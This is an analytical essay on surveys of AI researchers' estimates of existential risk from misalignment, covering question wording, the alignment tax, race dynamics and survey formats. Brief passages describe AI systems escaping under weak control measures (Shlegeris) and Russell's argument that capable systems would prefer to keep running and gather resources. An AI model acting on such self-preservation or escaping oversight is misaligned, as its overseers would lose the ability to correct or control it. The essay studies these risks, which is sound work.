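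A MIRI employee ran the survey, so people also suspected that his colleagues had responded in unusual numbers and raised the averages. MIRI staff made up 17 of the 117 recipients (15%) and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (19%). Correcting for this slight excess lowers the mean for Question 1 among those 27 from 28% to 26%. Dropping the five MIRI answers from the whole survey lowers the Question 1 mean from 30% to 25% and the median from 20% to 15%, while the median for Question 2 stays at 30%. MIRI's share therefore matters less than people feared, although some of the 17 respondents who named no employer could also work there.

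Many respondents doubted their own numbers. One, who answered 68% and 63%, wrote that a few more hours' thought or a change of mood could move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another had spent about three minutes on the question, though many days on related ones. A third, who answered 20% and 40%, wrote that "people shouldn't take these numbers seriously". The respondent who gave ranges felt that "something pathological" happened when answering at all. They thought such estimates were useful for choosing which problems to work on, but not for the people trying to solve this one. But someone at OpenAI had been thinking about similar questions for years, and their answers had hardly changed in the last two years.

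Averaging 43 people's answers reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share, and people who work in the same few offices and read the same forum probably share many.

Shah, who helped design the survey, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and advised readers not to conclude much from them about the actual level of risk. He also doubted them because researchers in the 2020 survey disagreed widely about which kind of AI catastrophe was most likely, which would be surprising if researchers knew how large the danger was.

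People have cited the figures without these warnings, including Bensinger himself. In April 2023, in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, he wrote that "91% of researchers" on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations had given double-digit probabilities to the loss in Question 2. The 91% is 39 of the 43 respondents who gave single figures, and those 39 are a third of everyone who received the survey. His list included DeepMind, which no respondent had named, and left out FHI, which had supplied more identifiable answers than any other organisation.

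A commenter compared this to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom believe in God, to show that most philosophers do. The comparison is a little unfair, since Bensinger did say which researchers he meant, but omitting the response rate is a real fault. The figure for "double-digit" answers also includes the five people who answered exactly 10% to Question 2, and without them it is 79%.

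## Misalignment that more technical research would not prevent

Most respondents to the 2021 survey gave a higher answer to Question 2 than to Question 1. Many explained their answers in comments, and most of the reasons they gave had little to do with how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make AI systems pursue what people intend. So although the gap between a respondent's two answers sets a lower limit on one probability, it is not a reliable measure of how hard they think alignment is.

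### What the gap measures

Let *A* be a drastic loss that the large effort would have prevented, and *M* a drastic loss from misalignment. Question 1 asks for the probability of *A* and Question 2 for the probability of *M*. Many losses are both, and these cancel when one answer is subtracted from the other:

P(*M*) − P(*A*) = P(*M* without *A*) − P(*A* without *M*)

The first term on the right is the chance of a misalignment catastrophe that would have happened even with the large effort. The second is the chance of a catastrophe that did not involve misalignment but that the effort would have prevented. The second term can't be negative, so the first is at least as large as the gap.

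The misalignment risk that more technical research would not prevent may be much larger than the gap between the two answers. Two people answered 25% and 30%, a gap of 5 points. They might think that more research would leave 5 points of misalignment risk and prevent no other losses. But they would give the same answers if they thought it would leave 15 points and prevent 10 points of other losses.

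The probability of *M* without *A* also has an upper limit, because it can't exceed the probability of *M* or the probability that *A* is absent. The person who answered 20% and 90%, the widest gap in the survey, must therefore give a probability between 70% and 80% to misalignment that research would not prevent. For the person who answered 10% and 5%, the formula gives −5 points, which sets no useful lower limit on *M* without *A*. However, at least 5 of the 10 points in their first answer must come from losses unrelated to misalignment.

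The formula also works on means. The mean answers were about 30% and 40%, so on average respondents gave at least a 10% chance to misalignment that the effort would not prevent. Calculating the limits for each respondent and then averaging them gives a range of about 11% to 27%. Medians can't be subtracted this way. The two medians also differ by 10 points, but the median gap between a respondent's two answers was 5 points.

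This assumes that both answers are unconditional probabilities. If a respondent instead gave the risk assuming that research falls short, the difference between the answers is meaningless.

The five people with the widest gaps, who account for half of the average gap, all explained their answers. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by Carlsmith, draws a distinction that helps sort their reasons. It separates the "problem profile", the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, from the "competence profile", civilisation's capacity to respond. Competence depends on progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risks, and the ability to hold back the development of dangerous capabilities. Bensinger's large-effort world has vastly more progress in safety methods but is otherwise like ours, so it is no better at evaluating risks or holding back capabilities. A misalignment catastrophe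 could therefore happen there because researchers couldn't solve the technical problem, or because people misjudged the danger or wouldn't slow down. Only the first possibility, and part of what respondents wrote about the cost of safety, concerns how hard alignment is.

### Solutions that builders ignore or botch

A strategy researcher at FHI answered 10% and 12%, explaining that even if researchers solve the technical problems, the people who build AGI might not follow their advice. These answers fit the questions as worded if the builders would have ignored any method, however good. But the two-point gap can't be used to measure how difficult the technical problems are, because it covers futures in which researchers have solved them.

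A technical researcher at MIRI, who answered 26% and 66%, listed the same reason first of three. They wrote that perhaps the first group to build a transformative system "will implement the solution poorly or not at all". They didn't say how much each reason contributed to the 40-point difference between their answers.

The respondent who assumed that the researchers would only hand over a blueprint was a technical researcher at OpenAI, who answered 15% and 30%. If the researchers were to build the first AGI themselves, this respondent would have answered about 30% to both questions, so the handover accounted for the entire gap between the two answers.

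Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, thinks it is quite plausible that a company would neglect a safety method that works. In *Ten people on the inside*, he describes a careful standard under which a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, but he doubts that developers will hold themselves to it under competitive pressure. At the other extreme, he imagines a company that is in a hurry, bad at safety measures and unwilling to try hard. Perhaps ten of its employees worry about misalignment, and they have about 3% of its computing power and very little influence. Any measure they introduce has to use few resources and not slow anyone else down, or the company will drop it.

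Shlegeris concludes that researchers should develop methods that work on a small budget. This weakens the claim that research can't help with careless builders, since the large effort might produce measures that need so few resources that even a reckless company would use them. Botched implementation is probably even easier to reduce, since two centuries of work could go into tests and tools that are hard to misuse. A commenter drawing on experience at Google was more pessimistic, arguing that almost any useful measure disrupts other people's work, and that 0.3% of the computing power was a better guess than 3%. If so, more of the gap would remain after the research effort.

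Respondents also disagreed about whether to count such failures in Question 1. The CHAI researcher who answered 68% and 63% counted them, but the FHI researcher left them out. Two people with the same beliefs about careless companies could therefore give the higher probability to different questions.

### Safety that costs too much

The MIRI researcher's second reason was that alignment might always reduce capability, in which case competition would lead to disaster. Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for what developers give up by making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with this tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it through technical research.

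*Safety tax functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two pictures of the problem. In one, somebody finds a solution and developers can then stop investing in safety. In the other, developers must spend something like a constant share of their resources on safety forever. The post treats both as special cases of a safety tax that varies with how capable the technology is. The word "always" places the MIRI researcher's worry in the second picture, in which research may lower the tax but never gets rid of it.

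Even so, a permanent tax need not lead to catastrophe. If safety reduced a system's performance by 1%, a company could accept the loss and stay competitive, but at 50% it probably couldn't. How small research can make the tax is a technical matter, and a good part of what people mean when they call alignment hard. Whether developers will accept the tax depends on how they compete. The MIRI researcher's reason involves both the size of the tax and developers' willingness to accept it, so the gap only partly reflects technical difficulty.

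There is some evidence that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They took account of their opponent's last choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that developers who fully understand a risk may still take it, because a rival's behaviour affects how much they stand to lose by being cautious. A laboratory game can't show how strong this effect would be among companies or governments, which have far more at stake and can also negotiate.

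In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model such a race between states mathematically. In their model, competition doesn't always lead to recklessness. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the state that is behind is close to the leader, it cuts corners to gain an advantage.

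They also found that safety improvements can lose some or all of their benefit through risk compensation: when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer encourages their use. Anyone who assumed that safer methods would not change the builders' behaviour would therefore give too high an answer to Question 1. At worst, the large effort could cause a loss that our world avoids.

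A race can raise the answer to Question 1 as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between parties determined to be first, presumably the United States and China, would leave less time and fewer resources for alignment work. A catastrophe caused by that shortage counts toward Question 1, because the large effort would have prevented it. But if the race causes a catastrophe by making builders reject methods that already exist, that catastrophe counts toward the gap between the two answers. Someone who blames "the race" for most of the risk might therefore give almost any pair of answers.

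### Problems without a solution

The MIRI researcher's third reason, that alignment might be impossible, is directly about difficulty and also follows from the wording. The gap can still understate this worry for anyone who expects governments to stop once researchers prove that alignment is impossible. The MIRI researcher might not expect that, having also feared that competition would lead to doom.

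A strategy researcher at Open Philanthropy answered 15% and 50%, citing a different kind of impossibility. Human preferences may be so incoherent, and so dependent on how people arrive at them, that "there was never any robust win available". An AI could then only shape people's preferences into something arbitrary and satisfy those, and people who had reached their values by a slightly different route would have disliked the result.

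The respondent wondered whether this was a central example of a future worth less than it could have been, and the doubt seems justified. Humanity has lost something only if a better future was possible. If every available future would look arbitrary from some other starting point, it isn't clear what it has lost. Counting these cases stretches Question 2, although they do describe one way alignment might be hard, since its target might not exist.

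Another MIRI researcher, who answered 80% and 70%, thought a lot depended on whether "wanted" meant people's current values or their values after reflection. An AI that satisfied people's current values could be aligned in the first sense but badly misaligned in the second. Bensinger did not make clear in Question 2 or its notes which one he meant.

### When technical research is not enough

A second strategy researcher at Open Philanthropy answered 20% and 50%, because "deployment-related work" seemed very important and they assumed that technical research excluded it. The 30-point gap may reflect where they drew that boundary more than their views on misalignment. Working out how to release a system in stages, or how to detect and stop it when it misbehaves, seems to fit Bensinger's definition of technical safety research, but persuading a company to do these things doesn't. The respondent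 didn't explain which kind of work they had in mind, so they may have narrowed the question unintentionally.

The person who answered 20% and 90% gave a more general version of this reason. They said humanity needed a major effort on a much broader "basket of things", and that enough technical research was "necessary but not sufficient". The question as worded adds only research in the large-effort world, so on this view most of the misalignment catastrophes still happen there. The respondent admitted that the numbers were "a bit made-up", but this pair accounts for about a sixth of the survey's average gap.

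Misalignment that more technical research would not prevent probably also includes cases caused by poor international coordination. *Alignment is not all you need*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers might fail to implement even a real solution, and that those who slow down for safety risk losing ground to less careful competitors. Several countries are developing advanced AI, so national rules wouldn't be enough. A worldwide agreement would be slow to reach, and hard to enforce because anyone who broke it would stand to gain a lot.

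A respondent who gives a low answer to Question 1 can still consider research important. Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 90% as things stand, 70% with the research effort alone, 80% with much better governance alone, and 10% with both. If neither effort does harm, this person should answer 20% to Question 1 and 10% to an equivalent question about governance. Neither answer includes the remaining 50 points of preventable risk, because preventing them takes both efforts. The gap between this person's answers would be wide even if they thought the technical problem was quite easy.

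In a comment on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a LessWrong reader objected that Question 1 oddly called an AI catastrophe a result of too little technical research, when many other things, including better world governance, could also prevent one. The objection is reasonable in ordinary speech, but under Bensinger's note, the only test is whether the research would have made the difference, even if something else could have done so too. A respondent who divided the blame among several causes would give too low an answer to Question 1, which would make the gap too wide.

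### How much one reading can change

Four respondents gave enough detail to recalculate their gaps on a different reading of one of the questions.

| Answers to Questions 1 and 2 | What the other reading changes | Gap as answered | Gap on the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% | Question 2 leaves out futures without advanced AI | 40 points | About 5 points |
| 15%, 30% | The researchers build the first AGI themselves | 15 points | About 0 |
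| 48%, 56% | Question 2 covers any departure from deployers' intentions, good or bad | 8 points | −10 points |
| 98%, 96% | Disasters that careless deployers didn't mind risking no longer count as unintended | −2 points | −13 points |

The respondent in the third row answered as if "not doing what the people deploying them wanted" meant doing things that were bad for the future overall. On a literal reading, their answer to Question 2 would have been 38%.

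Changing all four answers would lower the survey's average gap only from about 10 points to about 8. For those four respondents, though, the choice of reading affects their answers more than anything they believe about how hard alignment is. A fifth respondent, at MIRI, answered 50% and 70% while imagining alignment research going "much better" than it is, rather than the ideal civilisational effort. If they had imagined the full effort, their answer to Question 1 would presumably have been higher and their gap smaller.

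### Why some answers match or reverse

A technical researcher who answered 25% and 30% thought the two figures should be close because a civilisation with enough slack for a large research effort could remove most of the risk. But Bensinger's large-effort world differs from ours only in its research, so the respondent answered a different question. They credited research with the benefits of restraint, which Carlsmith treats as a separate part of competence. Their 5-point gap is therefore probably too small, and readers could mistake their confidence in a patient civilisation for confidence that alignment is solvable.

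The person who answered 10% and 5% was the one who hoped that a truly massive effort could repair failures of cooperation. Their examples included nuclear war, climate change and the "production web", which comes from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It contains several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause.

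The wording of Question 1 allows for this, but the respondent found their second answer "a lot more grounded" than their first, which had to cover many disasters as well as the chance that research could fix them. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum had assumed the opposite. They estimated the total risk from AI at roughly 7% and treated that as the upper limit for the answer to Question 1, which would exclude nuclear wars that did not involve AI.

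Another reversal, 73% and 70%, came from a technical researcher who gave some weight to AI dangers that aren't misalignment but do have technical solutions. This follows directly from the wording. Misuse is a likely example, since developers already try to prevent it with access restrictions, monitoring and better security. (The forecaster had used misuse to make the opposite point, that people could still do terrible things with an aligned AI after a huge effort.)

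The most pessimistic respondent, who answered 98% to Question 1 and 96% to Question 2, had in mind a remote possibility that people would deliberately salvage a little of the future's value, vastly less than full alignment would have given them. Question 2 doesn't count that loss because the AI does what its deployers want, but better research would have saved far more of the value.

For reasons like these, a respondent's answers can hide a large chance of misalignment that research wouldn't prevent. Someone who answered 73% and 70% could believe there is a 27% chance of such misalignment, offset by a 30% chance of other losses that the research would have prevented. Nothing in this respondent's comment suggests that view, but a gap of −3 points doesn't rule it out.

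## How much future research the respondents were counting on

Someone who expects humanity to do plenty of safety research will give a low answer to Question 1, even if they think AI would be very dangerous without it. Bensinger didn't ask his respondents how much research they expected. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came closer in August 2020, when they asked researchers how large the risk would be if one group of people stopped working on the problem.

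### The 2020 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their survey to 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) answered. Most of the recipients worked at about a dozen organisations, including FHI, MIRI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the AI institute Mila in Montreal. The main aim was to find out which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers thought most likely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports the results on that question ("ac" and "jonasschuett" are Carlier's and Schuett's forum names). Clarke gave the overall probabilities in a forum comment on Bensinger's results.

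The survey's definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" included wars, misuse, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of what they could have achieved.

| 2020 survey: chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| If one community does no more safety or governance work | 32% | 25% |

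According to Astral Codex Ten, individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%. On average, respondents put about half the risk more than 50 years away. They were therefore guessing about research by people many of whom had not yet been born, and probably few respondents thought it through in detail.

The last row of the table comes from the withdrawn-effort question, which asked respondents to suppose that people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality do no more of this work. They were to assume that nothing else important changed, such as people's beliefs about the importance and tractability of AI risk. This was a sensible precaution. Respondents might otherwise have thought that the community stopped because it had learned that the danger was imaginary or that nothing could be done, and adjusted their risk estimates for that discovery as well as for the lost work.

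If the community stopped, companies or governments might hire other people to do some of the work, and the wording doesn't settle whether that counts as one of the forbidden changes. It is also unclear who belongs to the community. Respondents may or may not have counted a company's safety researcher who agrees with some of effective altruism's ideas but has never been to a meeting. Those who defined the community more broadly would have imagined losing more work, and so presumably gave higher answers.

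Astral Codex Ten describes the 25% as the risk "if we don't make a directed effort to prevent it". That goes too far, because the estimate assumes that everyone outside the community carries on. The risk if nobody did any safety research might be much higher than 25%, but the survey had no question about that.

### An illustration from both surveys

Respondents imagine less safety work in the withdrawn-effort question and more in Question 1. If the same people had answered both, their answers would give the risk at three levels of effort. In the 2020 survey, the mean risk estimate is 9 percentage points higher if the community's work stops. In the 2021 survey, the mean answer to Question 1 implies that a huge research effort would lower the risk by about 30 percentage points, assuming that the effort never causes a loss.

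Placing these on one scale requires a figure for total risk on the expected research path. The mean answer to Question 2, about 40%, is a better stand-in for what Bensinger's respondents would have said than the 2020 total of 23%, because subtracting 30 points from 23% leaves a risk of −7%. Starting from 40%, the risk is 49% if the community stops and 10% in the large-effort world. The community's expected work accounts for 9 of the 39 points between those two figures, or less than a quarter.

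If this held, it would mean that respondents expected far less safety research than would help. Anna and Ben, the imaginary respondents, both put the total risk at 20%. Stopping all safety research would add 72 points to Ben's estimate, and enough of it would remove only 8. For Anna, both figures are 16. With averages of 9 points added and 30 removed, the typical researcher would expect much less of the useful research to be done than Anna does, and would expect most of it never to happen.

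The medians give a milder result. The median answer to Question 1 is 20%, and the median rises by 15 points when the community stops, so the community's work would account for 15 points out of 35, or 43%. This figure is rough, but it is nearly double the other one.

The 9 points are also a poor measure of research on its own. They include the community's governance work, which makes them too large, and leave out everybody else's research, which makes them too small. Most of the respondents were also estimating how much the world would miss their own field, and people seldom underrate that. (The respondent who put the risk at 100% couldn't have given a higher figure for any world, and other very pessimistic people had little room to move.)

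### Why the two surveys cannot simply be joined

The negative risk reflects a larger problem. The 2020 survey asked about AI catastrophes from every cause and got a mean of 23%. Nine months later, Bensinger asked about single causes and got about 30% and 40%. The risk from all causes can't be lower than the risk from one of them, and Clarke remarked that his figures should have been the higher ones.

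The mismatch is larger if only the scenarios involving misaligned AI are counted. Clarke and colleagues asked people to suppose an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three of the five involve misaligned AI: a single system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, several systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking, and systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of the ones people care about. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%. Half of 23% is about 12%, less than a third of the 40% that Bensinger's respondents gave for misalignment. Half of the 2020 median of 10% is 5%, which Clarke also forecast as the median for both of Bensinger's questions.

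This calculation is crude. Misaligned AI may also cause some of the "other" scenarios, which had the highest median of the six, at 20%. If the most pessimistic people also put the most weight on misalignment, the true 2020 average would be above 12%, though it can't exceed 23%. The respondents also weren't sure of their scenario estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for being as certain as one is about a fair die. When a reader used the scenario figures to compare the value of different fields of work, Clarke objected that the scenarios overlap and don't match fields neatly, since some kinds of cooperation would make both misalignment and war less likely. The same caution applies to the claim that technical research could prevent only half the risk.

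Chance probably isn't the explanation. Bensinger's answers to Question 2 have a standard deviation of roughly 27 points, which makes their mean uncertain by about 4. Even if the 2020 answers had varied as much as their mean allows, with everyone at either 0% or 100%, a gap of 17 points between the two means would arise by luck only about one time in a hundred. The 7-point gap between the 2020 total and Question 1 could easily be luck, taken alone. (Neither group was a random sample, so these are only rough guides.)

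Both surveys went to people at FHI, MIRI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. Bensinger also invited people at DeepMind and current and recent OpenAI staff, while the 2020 survey went to many smaller groups, some of which didn't concentrate on advanced AI. The 2020 organisers wanted people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, whereas Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics. He guessed that his survey had therefore reached more alignment researchers who had thought little about forecasting, and that the earlier one had reached more people who had made a careful estimate but worked on something like biosecurity.

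This may not explain much. The six respondents who named OpenAI averaged 21% on Question 2, which lowered Bensinger's mean. The 16 who named no employer averaged about 45%. Some of them may have been among the people who had recently left, but nobody can check that.

A forum commenter who had taken the 2020 survey thought it had reached a broad audience, and that less expert respondents might defer to the apparent consensus. If experts give lower figures in public than in private, respondents who deferred to them would lower the survey's averages too. The commenter had answered about 65% and felt odd doing so, because they expected many reputable people to say 10%.

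Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in 2021. The MIRI respondents averaged 80% on Question 2, so this difference matters. But removing them leaves a mean of about 35%, and also removing everyone who named no employer, in case some worked at MIRI, leaves 28%. Even 28% is higher than the 2020 figure for AI catastrophes of all kinds and more than twice the rough 12% for misalignment.

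Clarke thought that a future worth "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", although the two surveys used these phrases to mean much the same thing. The first phrase invites people to think of all the ways a good future could have been better. A commenter made a similar point about any question that compares the future with its full potential, since humanity is unlikely to arrange everything perfectly and small early differences could have enormous effects later. For this reason, Bensinger had avoided asking whether the future would fall short of the maximum at all, but the word "drastically" may not have been enough to stop people from thinking about it that way.

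If many of the 2020 respondents thought only of extinction, they would have left out futures in which people survive under a permanent tyranny or waste most of their potential. This could explain much of the gap, but there is no way to measure the effect from either survey.

Bensinger's survey was much shorter, so it may have attracted busier people or those less interested in careful survey design. His known pessimism could also have nudged the answers upward. These effects would have to be large to matter, and no one knows whether they were.

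### How much the format of an answer matters

Bensinger's respondents typed in a number, while the 2020 respondents chose from a list of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look more normal. The list also put the low figures first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order made much difference.

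The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, has better evidence that format matters. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts estimated the risk of various disasters. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates first answered in percentages, and their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

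The institute then asked members of the same group again using a different format. It showed them examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and had them fill in X in "1 in X". It reported the results in 2023.

| Median estimate by the public, up to 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | The first divided by the second |
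|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explained the result. He thought that people who give a small number often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. As an example of how loosely people use such figures, he recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented herself as an optimist about AI while putting the chance of extinction at about 15%.

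The new format didn't necessarily bring out what people really believed. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely of its examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament, describes a long-known tendency to treat a tiny probability as zero until asked to think about it, and then to give it too much weight. The experiment also changed the use of odds and the examples at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

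How far this applies to AI safety researchers is uncertain. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute hadn't tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. Safety researchers have usually thought about the question beforehand, so the format should influence their answers less. The 2020 list is a small test of this, because it included "practically never" as an option. No estimate was below 0.1%, so apparently nobody chose the three smallest options.

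Confusion about tiny probabilities can't explain why one survey's mean was so much higher than the other's. Suppose everyone who answered under 20% to Question 1 really meant something close to zero. Replacing those 20 answers, out of 43, with zero would lower the mean from 30% to about 25% and leave the median at 20%. In the 2020 survey, half the respondents gave a total of 10% or less, and setting all of those answers to zero would lower the mean of 23% by no more than about 5 points. For the list of options to explain the gap, it must have led some people who would otherwise have written 50% or more to choose something much lower.

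Researchers still disagree about what the institute's result means. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, cited it as proof that wording can bias answers enormously. The post mainly criticized a newer survey, in which the institute offered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Even in the slowest, AI was doing about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and Bouchard thought this would lead respondents to expect fast progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the newer survey, replied that Bouchard was mistaking a problem with measuring low probabilities for framing effects in general. He agreed that framing always has some influence and said the institute was testing for it in its expert panel.

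Murphy's distinction is useful here. The 750,000-fold difference is weak evidence about researchers who think the risk is 20% or 40%. Bensinger's complaint about the list concerns ordinary framing effects, which are usually far smaller, but a shift from 20% to 10% would still matter. An experiment could test for such a shift by giving half of a group of safety researchers the list and the other half a blank box.

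### What a low or high answer to Question 1 could mean

Since the two surveys can't supply each other's missing figures, an answer to Question 1 still has to be read without knowing what research the respondent expected. A low answer can come from four quite different beliefs:

- Humanity will do enough research anyway, so a huge effort would add little.
- The problem is easy, and the risk would be low even with little research.
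- The problem is insoluble, and no amount of research would help.
- Researchers will find solutions, but the people building AI won't use them.

Two of these beliefs are optimistic and two are very pessimistic. An average of low answers combines them, so an optimist who cites it may be relying partly on people who expect catastrophe.

A respondent might give a high answer for two main reasons. They may think that a moderate amount of safety research would be enough but that humanity will do very little. Or they may expect a good deal of research but think the problem is so hard that solving it would take something like ten thousand people working for 200 years. The first respondent should want more funding immediately, while the second might prefer to delay AGI, because no likely increase in funding would be enough.

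The invented respondents below differ only in these ways. For simplicity, the large effort never causes a loss in these examples, so the answer to Question 1 is the total risk minus the risk in the large-effort world.

| What the respondent believes | Total risk | Risk if all safety research stops | Risk with ten times the expected research | Risk in the large-effort world | The same, if every developer uses the best method | Question 1 |
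|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough research will happen | 5% | 60% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| The problem is easy | 5% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| The problem is insoluble | 80% | 82% | 79% | 77% | 77% | 3% |
| Solutions will go unused | 80% | 82% | 79% | 77% | 5% | 3% |
| Little research will happen | 70% | 75% | 20% | 10% | 8% | 60% |
| The problem is extremely hard | 70% | 75% | 65% | 10% | 8% | 60% |

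Among people with low answers, the total risk estimate separates the optimists from the pessimists. To find out whether an optimist is counting on future research, researchers have to ask how high the risk would be without it. For a pessimist, it is more useful to ask how high the risk would be if every developer adopted the best method that the large research effort could produce. Someone who thinks the problem is insoluble would hardly change their estimate, while someone who worries about careless companies would lower it a lot.

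A question about halting research doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of respondents who give high answers. Both expect the research to fail as things stand, so they would expect a halt to make little difference. They disagree about what would happen if there were several times as much research, and neither the 2020 nor the 2021 survey included a question about that.

The answers to Question 2 help a little in explaining the low answers to Question 1. In Bensinger's survey, 20 people answered under 20% to Question 1, but only 14 did so for Question 2. So at least six people gave a low figure for too little research and a higher one for misalignment, which suggests that they expected research to fail or go unused, though some may only have read the questions differently. Up to 14 people gave low answers to both, and their answers don't show whether they were confident in future research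 or thought the problem was easy.

The withdrawn-effort question better shows how much future research respondents were counting on. The median estimate rose from 10% to 25% when they were asked to suppose that the community's work disappeared. Some people with low estimates were probably relying on that work rather than assuming AI was safe by nature. The published averages don't prove this, because they don't pair each person's total estimate with their answer about the withdrawal. The 2020 answers also can't be used to interpret the low ones in Bensinger's survey, because the two groups answered so differently in general.

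A question with a deadline can also get a low answer from people who expect a catastrophe after the deadline. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, against 25% for a group of worried participants. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes, the sceptics said 30% and the others 40%. Rodriguez's reaction, included in Rodriguez and Harris, was that the sceptics were apparently confident only that trouble would take longer to arrive, not that things would go well. Bensinger's questions had no end date, so a belief that AGI is far off shouldn't by itself have produced a low answer, though it might have done so if a respondent thought that a later arrival would give researchers time to finish.

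A future survey could ask most of these questions directly. Morris suggests moving from "How likely is Y?" to "How likely is Y if society goes down this or that policy path?", and levels of research effort would suit that form. Respondents could give the risk with no further safety research, with the amount they expect, with ten times as much and with Bensinger's huge effort. They would also have to say what amount they expect, in researchers or in money, because "ten times as much" would mean a different amount for each of them.

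Stan Pinsent, commenting on the same post, proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. Anyone who put total AI risk at 23% and the risk from too little safety research at 30% would learn, before submitting the form, that they had rated one source of risk higher than the total. Some would correct a mistake, and others might explain that they were counting a nuclear war that better AI research could have prevented.

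## AI Impacts questions on the value and priority of safety research

The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to people who work on AI risk and have an obvious reason to think it matters. AI Impacts sends its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to a much larger group, people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. Most of them work on something else. The venues were NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and the 2023 round had 2,778. Grace and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account of both rounds in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

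A fourth round of the survey took place in 2024. On 31 October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods, that the 2024 results were "coming soon". They had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by January 2026, so the answers from October 2023 remained the latest published.

Three parts of the questionnaire bear on safety research. None of them asks how likely a catastrophe from too little research is.

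### Russell's problem

About half the respondents in 2023 read a short passage in which Stuart Russell explains why very capable AI might be dangerous. He says the danger comes from the ability to make good decisions, not from machines becoming conscious. "Good" here means scoring well on whatever objective the system has, and that objective may not match human values, which are hard to define. He adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep running and to gather resources, because both help it with its task.

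The passage then gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble. If the outcome depends on *n* variables but the objective includes only *k* of them, a system that maximises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, an AI that runs a dam solely to generate electricity would flood the valley below for one more kilowatt-hour, because the water level there is not part of its objective.

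Respondents then answered three questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) give the share of respondents who chose each answer.

| Question | Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | No, not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| | No, not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| | Yes, moderately important | 24% | 32% |
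| | Yes, very important | 37% | 41% |
| | Yes, among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less valuable | 10% | 8% |
| | Less valuable | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable | 33% | 39% |
| | More valuable | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more valuable | 8% | 9% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier | 5% | 3% |
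| | Easier | 9% | 10% |
| | As hard | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 26% | 21% |

In both years, more than half called the alignment problem at least very important, and 57% called it harder than other problems in AI. Far fewer thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. In 2022, 27% thought it more valuable and 40% thought it less valuable. In 2023, the shares were 31% and 30%. The claim that machine-learning researchers consider alignment important but less worth working on therefore reflects the 2022 result. In 2023, they considered it important and about as worthwhile to work on as other problems.

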